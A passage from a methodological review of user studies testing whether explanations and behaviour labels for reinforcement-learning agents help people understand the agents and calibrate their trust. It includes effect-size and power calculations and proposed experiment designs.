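| The action only | −0.04 (0.11) | −0.05 (0.14) |
| The action and its estimated value | −0.10 (0.35) | −0.07 (0.21) |
| Concepts chosen by the rules | 0.26 (0.32) | Not tested |
| Concepts retrieved by the system | 0.22 (0.19) | −0.04 (0.19) |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered | Not tested | 0.03 (0.19) |
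| Retrieved concepts, grouped over time | Not tested | 0.10 (0.15) |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered and grouped | Not tested | 0.16 (0.18) |

Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. For the retrieved concepts in Connect 4, compared with no explanation, d is 0.254/0.209, or about 1.2. For the filtered and grouped concepts in Lunar Lander, it is about 1.1. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But with 15 people per group, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.0 in Connect 4 and 0.3 to 1.9 in Lunar Lander.

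The Connect 4 result may also be weaker than it looks. The paper reports a t statistic of 3.08 for the comparison with the no-explanation group, but its means and standard deviations imply about 2.7, which is borderline for a test that allows for all ten comparisons between five groups. The t statistic for Lunar Lander is consistent with the reported means and standard deviations.

The unfiltered concepts did not help in Lunar Lander because the text hardly changed from one step to the next. Moving towards the centre, slowing down and reducing tilt appeared together in more than 99% of the explained steps in the training data. Filtering left out position or tilt unless it had passed a threshold at which the agent usually began to correct it. Grouping combined repeated patterns into statements such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Only the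 two changes together produced a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. A2CR's labels are also repetitive in World 1, so they may need similar changes before they help people understand the agent.

These studies measured how well people learned to play, which is different from understanding the agent. Das and colleagues didn't tell participants that the expert player was an AI. The researchers also derived the scores and the concepts from the same reward functions. In Connect 4, for example, players earned points for taking the centre, making three in a row and blocking a win, so people could see from the explanations what the researchers would reward.

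No group saw mismatched explanations either, so reading good strategies might have helped just as much even if the explanations hadn't fitted the moves. As in the Ms. Pacman study, people's opinions were of little use. Participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, including those whose scores hadn't.

### Labels that name a subgoal

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested labels that give an action's purpose. Their 105 participants ran a simulated restaurant kitchen, in seven groups of 15. Six groups got advice from a planning program, and the seventh got none. Some advised participants saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Others also saw the meal it was for ("Chop the tomato for the salad meal"). A third version listed everything the action could contribute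 to, such as the salad, the pasta or the burger. For three of the six advised groups, the researchers corrupted about 15% of the recommendations.

People followed good recommendations at similarly high rates with all three kinds of advice. In one of the two games with advice, however, those who saw the subgoal avoided significantly more bad recommendations than those who saw only the action (d of about 1.0) or the longer list (d of about 1.1). People who had seen subgoals also performed more reliably than the others in a final game with no advice, so they had learned something from the labels that they could use later.

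The longer list was accurate, but a label that covers three possible purposes doesn't help much in deciding whether to chop the tomato now.

This is the most direct evidence that short labels can help people catch mistakes, but the setting was favourable. The program planned its actions to complete particular meals, so the researchers knew the subgoal of each action, which they couldn't be sure of with a learned policy. To create a bad recommendation, they replaced the right action with one needed for a later meal, so naming the meal probably gave the mistake away. Labels such as "hovering" or "prospect" wouldn't expose an error so directly.

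### Following a decision tree

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) studied a post-hoc method with 50 participants. They trained a PPO agent on Ms. Pacman and fitted a decision tree to imitate it. The tree leads to an action through a series of tests on 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Participants used the tree to work out the action in four situations and then rated their trust in it.

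This study is relevant because it uses an actor-critic agent, but its task shows little about whether people understand that agent. Someone could answer correctly by following the tree as a flowchart, without knowing what the agent is doing, because the 16 features have no names and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output rather than the original agent's action.

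The study had no comparison group, and the paper presents the answers only as charts, with no average accuracy or statistical test. The published questions also don't fit the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree begins with feature 13. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility, but this study can't establish that.

### A study for a labelling module

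A developer could test A2CR's labels with four groups of people who watch the same clips of the Mario agent:

| Group | What accompanies the clips |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| True labels | The Reasoner's label for each step |
| Shuffled labels | The sequence of labels from a different clip of the same length |
| Post-hoc method | A second clip of the trained agent in a similar situation |

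Using the whole label sequence from another clip preserves the usual mix of labels and how often they change, but the labels no longer depend on what Mario is doing. World 1 would be a poor choice for this test because so many of its labels are "breakout" that a shuffled label would match the true one about 67% of the time, compared with about 27% in World 3.

The post-hoc group uses similar examples because that method did best in the Ms. Pacman study. A comparison with saliency maps would show little if the maps didn't help people understand the agent.

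Participants first watch 12 clips with their group's explanation. These clips are slowed down enough to read the labels. They then watch 20 new clips without explanations. When each clip stops, they predict which of four things Mario will do in the next three seconds: jump on an enemy, jump over one, collect a coin, or stop or turn back. Each answer is correct for five clips, so always giving the same answer scores 25%.

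To find the correct answer for each clip, the developer runs the policy 100 times from the point where the clip stops, and keeps the clip only if the same one of the four outcomes happens first in at least 90 runs. Some clips should come from levels edited to move the coins or enemies, so that a mistaken belief about the agent leads to a wrong answer.

The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose the developer chooses 10 percentage points, or two more correct clips out of 20, and expects scores of around 45%. Luck alone gives scores on 20 questions a standard deviation of about 11 points. If real differences between people add 10 points, the total is √(11² + 10²), or about 15. The formula given earlier for the number of random seeds also gives the number of people needed per group:

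n = 16 × (15/10)² = 36

The study compares the group shown the true labels with three other groups, though, so the usual 5% significance level has to be divided by three. This raises the multiplier from 16 to 21, and each group then needs 48 people. Das and colleagues excluded one in eight recruits for making no effort, so the developer would need to recruit 55 per group, or 220 in total. Towers and colleagues paid participants £5 for about 14 minutes. Even at £10 each, paying 220 people would cost £2,200 before the recruitment site's fees.

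Fifteen people per group would be far too few. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 15 points or more. A pilot with 20 people is a sensible way to check the assumed standard deviation of 15 points, because each group would need 84 people if the standard deviation were 20.

The developer should write down what would count as failure before collecting any data. With 48 people per group, the margin of error on a difference is about 6 points. If the true labels beat the shuffled ones by 1 point, the real difference is probably between −5 and 7 points, which rules out the 10-point improvement. That result would count against the module even if its labels are accurate and people like them.

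To succeed, the true labels must help people understand the agent better than the shuffled labels do, and better than no explanation does. The second comparison is needed because wrong labels may confuse people and make the true ones look good. If the true labels pass both tests but help less than the similar examples, they contain useful information, but the developer would do better to show people more clips of the agent.

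## Testing whether people trust the agent when they should

A label should help people rely on an agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Higher trust alone doesn't achieve that. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong action from the agent, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. A label can reduce one and increase the other, so a test has to count them separately.

### An accurate label that makes decisions worse

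Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 deliveries and picks up the wrong bin for 20 of them. A supervisor can let each delivery continue or stop it. Without labels, the supervisor usually checks the bin number on a camera. The developer then adds a label to the screen, and it reads "progressing" for nearly every delivery.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct deliveries allowed to continue | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
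| Wrong deliveries allowed to continue | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All deliveries allowed to continue | 76% | 92% |
| Right decisions by the supervisor | 84% | 80% |

The label is accurate, because the robot is getting closer to its destination. But the label gives no information about the bin, and it reassures the supervisor, who checks the camera less often. Under-reliance falls from 10 deliveries to 4, while over-reliance rises from 6 to 16. The supervisor now makes 80% of decisions correctly, which is no better than never stopping the robot.

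The time lost to each mistake can make this worse. If a needless stop wastes one minute and a wrong delivery wastes 20, the total time wasted rises from 130 minutes to 324. A questionnaire would probably not reveal the problem, since the supervisor does trust the robot more.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators facing simulated attacks, uses a more detailed measure. It logs each operator's decision before and after they see the AI's output. The most important cases are those where only one of the two, the operator's first decision or the AI's output, was right. The operator should switch if the AI was right and keep the first decision if the AI was wrong.

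Suppose there are 20 cases where the operator is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the operator switches in 15 of them (75%). In another 10 cases the operator is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the operator holds firm in four (40%). The AI's advice has corrected 15 mistakes and caused six, so it helped overall. But because the operator resists wrong advice only 40% of the time, the advice would do more harm than good if the AI were wrong more often.

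Asking for a first decision takes time, which the supervisor of a moving robot may not have, and it may make people more careful than usual. Researchers can instead compare people who see labels with people who don't, as in the table.

### When people can correct the concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottlenecks that gave people a second opinion. All three models were classifiers, and none used reinforcement learning. The results are relevant because people saw readable labels and then had to decide whether to follow a model, but they are only indirect evidence about a labelling module.

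In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs and chose between melanoma, a skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale". They could move a slider to change a concept and update the diagnosis. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

All the experts could change concepts, and seven did, on about 32 of the 120 photographs the group examined. Experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they changed nothing, nearly 12 points above its accuracy, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they changed any concepts. Furby and colleagues conclude that experts who left the concepts alone trusted the model too much, and that changing concepts helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy.

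That conclusion goes too far. The experts chose which photographs to work on, and presumably picked those where the model looked wrong, so they would have agreed with it less often on these even if the sliders had no effect. An agreement rate that equals the model's accuracy also doesn't show good calibration. If the model gets seven of ten diagnoses right, an expert who accepts all three wrong diagnoses and four of the right ones agrees with it 70% of the time but is right about only four of the ten photographs.

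We can make a better estimate from the published totals. The experts agreed with the model's original diagnosis 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, they agreed with the model in about 90% of the cases where it was right and about half of those where it was wrong. Nobody recorded what the experts would have decided without the model, so they may have made some of the same mistakes on their own.

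After experts changed the concepts in Furby and colleagues' study, agreement with the model's final diagnosis was still 65.6%. The study also reports that agreement rose by almost 13 points, but the higher figure counts agreement with any diagnosis the model gave while the expert was moving the sliders.

In the second study, 104 lay people played 15 games of Blackjack each, the first of them without the model. The model looked at a picture of the cards and recommended a move, which it had learned from a strategy guide. Half the participants had a model that was 98.9% accurate in testing, and half had one that was 81.3% accurate. The table shows the groups that couldn't change concepts:

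| Model's accuracy | What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | Recommended move | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| 98.9% | Recommended move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| 81.3% | Recommended move | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| 81.3% | Recommended move and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised both agreement and accuracy, but the tests were one-sided (p = 0.036 and 0.042), and neither result would reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The first row shows under-reliance, since people rejected about a fifth of the model's recommendations even though it was almost always right. The last two columns are not directly comparable because Furby and colleagues must have calculated them differently. A person who agrees with a 98.9% accurate model only 84.5% of the time could not choose the best move 91% of the time.

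Another 52 participants could change concepts, and 23 did. Their agreement with the model rose from 77% before the changes to 83% after them, but their accuracy was not statistically significantly higher than that of other participants. People's changes tended to make the better model's recommendations worse, probably because they were altering concepts that were already right. The model then gave them a wrong recommendation that matched their own mistake. A developer who lets users edit concepts should therefore keep showing the original recommendation next to the new one.

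### Deciding whether to keep a retrained agent

The closest evidence for actor-critic agents comes from *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025). The researchers used PPO to train six agents to collect coloured balls in a grid world while avoiding lava. Each agent learned from different rewards, so some put too little weight on the lava or preferred the wrong balls. Participants had to judge the agents without labels, by watching them play.

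Each of the 280 participants watched an agent, marked the moves they disagreed with, and gave the moves they would have preferred. The system then proposed replacing the agent with whichever other trained agent best matched these corrections. After five rounds, participants chose whether they or the final agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score.

The four groups differed in how they learned about each replacement. The 69 people in the control group read a notice, and the system made the change automatically. The others watched the old and new agents side by side and could reject the new one. For 62 people, both agents played on the board where the participant had made the corrections. For 76, they played on a random board, and for 73, they played on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

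In the control group, 74% of changes to the agent improved its score on the board the participant had corrected, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards. When a change made the average worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the corrected board again. The reported test statistic is consistent with 56 right choices out of 77 in the first group and 29 out of 69 in the second. The second group was wrong more often than right about these harmful changes, presumably because the new agent had improved on the one board they could see.

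These differences are large, but the tests seem to treat each choice as independent, even though one person could make five. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Choosing the most informative board requires the agents' true scores, and a developer who has those scores can simply tell people which agent is better. The method would be more useful if it could find informative boards without the scores, for instance by looking for ones where a labelling module gives the two agents different labels.

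The group that saw the largest differences delegated the most. In one-sided tests, it delegated significantly more than the random-board group (p = 0.02) but not significantly more than the corrected-board group (p = 0.068) or the control group (p = 0.078). Solomon and colleagues give the delegation rates only in a chart.

More delegation isn't good in itself, so better evidence of well-placed trust is that, within the largest-difference group, the people who delegated had better agents than the people who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. The largest-difference group also had better agents on average, scoring 9.77 compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the control group. But Solomon and colleagues don't compare each agent's score with what its participant would have scored, so some people may have delegated to an agent that played worse than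 they would have.

Satisfaction was again a poor guide to how well people judged the agents. The three groups that watched the agents rated the explanations about equally, at 4.6 to 5.0 out of 7. Again, people who saw the corrected board gave the highest ratings for understanding how their feedback had changed the agent, although they were much worse at spotting harmful changes.

### Explanations that persuade

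Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check the answers themselves. There were five groups of 25:

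| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

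Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column). They conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their table it was highest with no explanation. The one-sided argument made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones. Only the two-sided version clearly made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

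The participants' ratings support the researchers' concern better. When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right.

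These results may not apply to labels, because a label such as "hovering" is much less persuasive than a page of argument. A developer could still use the two-sided design by showing some evidence against the label, such as the second most likely category. Showing the module's confidence might not be enough, because in another study that Palod and colleagues cite, confidence scores improved people's trust calibration but not their decisions.

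Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents that follow a hand-written tree of goals and plans. Unlike a learned policy, such an agent has known reasons for its actions, so a program can produce a true explanation from the tree.

A full explanation can be long. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers the kitchen to the coffee shop. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent fetched its own card instead of borrowing one. It leaves out what the two options share, so only two parts remain: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use it.

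Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and the third saw none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full explanations. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none.

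This is a useful warning that even a true explanation can lower trust if it is too long. But Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy and didn't test whether people would catch a mistake, so the study can't show over-reliance. The study also excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions were inconsistent, which may have affected the trust results.

### Trust ratings from eight experts

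*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a post-hoc method that draws a graph of how named features of a game affect one another. It tests the method on MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and attack. The features are counts chosen by experts, such as the number of enemy barracks. An arrow from one feature to another means that changing the first would change the second, according to a statistical model fitted to recorded games.

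Eight experienced strategy game players used the graphs and then rated three statements about trust from 1 to 5. The average was 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate their next moves, and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with their strategies.

These ratings show that this group liked the graphs. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 4.38 would have a margin of error of about 0.6, so a much larger group of similar people would probably also give a favourable average. But the researchers recruited the players through a mailing list for graduate students and were present on the video call, which may have encouraged generous answers. No one rated a rival method on the same questions, so the figures can't show that the graphs increased trust.

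They also can't show that the trust was deserved. In a separate test on a simplified version of the game, the graphs predicted the agent's action correctly 86% of the time. A good test of calibration would include the 14% of cases where the graphs were wrong and check whether people became more doubtful, but the experts were not tested this way. People can also feel confident about an agent they have misunderstood, as the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues showed.

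The experts did make some predictions. Each answered one question with a graph and a different one without it, and all eight were right with the graph, compared with four without. That is encouraging, but a standard paired test on these results gives p = 0.125, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was exploratory and too small for statistical comparisons. The graphs may also have come close to giving away the answers. One question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph showed how the units affected one another.

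A small panel is better at finding problems. One expert was confused because each of two unit types seemed to reduce the number of the other, until the experimenter explained that the agent was choosing between them. A developer can fix a problem like that after hearing about it once.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations of an agent reported more trust than a control group that didn't (p ≈ 0.034). The control group makes this better evidence that explanations raise trust than ratings alone would be, but the result doesn't show whether people relied on the agent at the right times.

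### Evidence from deployed systems

A brief search found no field trial in which operators saw labels for a learned agent's behaviour. Some may exist, because the search didn't look separately at driving or robotics, and companies may not publish their trials. Driving models such as Alpamayo-R1 can output reasons for their plans, but tests of whether those reasons match the path don't measure how drivers respond to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) cites several designs for explainable agents that keep aircraft apart, but the designs alone don't show how people respond to the agents.

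*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* provides a good model for a trial. Physicians examined six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an experimenter playing a nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. The study included both safe and unsafe AI recommendations, so it could distinguish justified reliance from over-reliance. Other doctors tried the cases beforehand, and their judgements agreed with the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" ratings 93% of the time. However, the patients were mannequins, so mistakes couldn't harm anyone, and physicians on a busy ward would have less time to think.

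Developers of language-model agents already use classifiers to sort requests, outputs and actions into categories such as permitted and prohibited, so labelling an agent's behaviour can be practical outside the laboratory. But this is not evidence that labels help users decide when to trust an agent. The labels often go to an automatic filter or to the developer's own staff, and a filter can work well without anyone understanding the agent better.

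For the warehouse robots, a developer could run a field trial, switching the labels on for some shifts and off for others in random order. Each supervisor should work both kinds of shift, so that differences in how careful they are don't distort the comparison. The system would log every decision to stop a robot or leave it alone, and someone who doesn't know whether the labels were on would later judge if the decision was right.

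The number of faults would limit the trial. Suppose supervisors miss 30% of faults without labels, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% with them. The trial would need about 300 faults with labels and 300 without. At five faults a day, that would take 120 days, or longer if some supervisors are much better than others at noticing faults. Staging harmless faults, such as loading the wrong bin on purpose, would shorten the trial. Supervisors should be told that faults may be staged, but not when.
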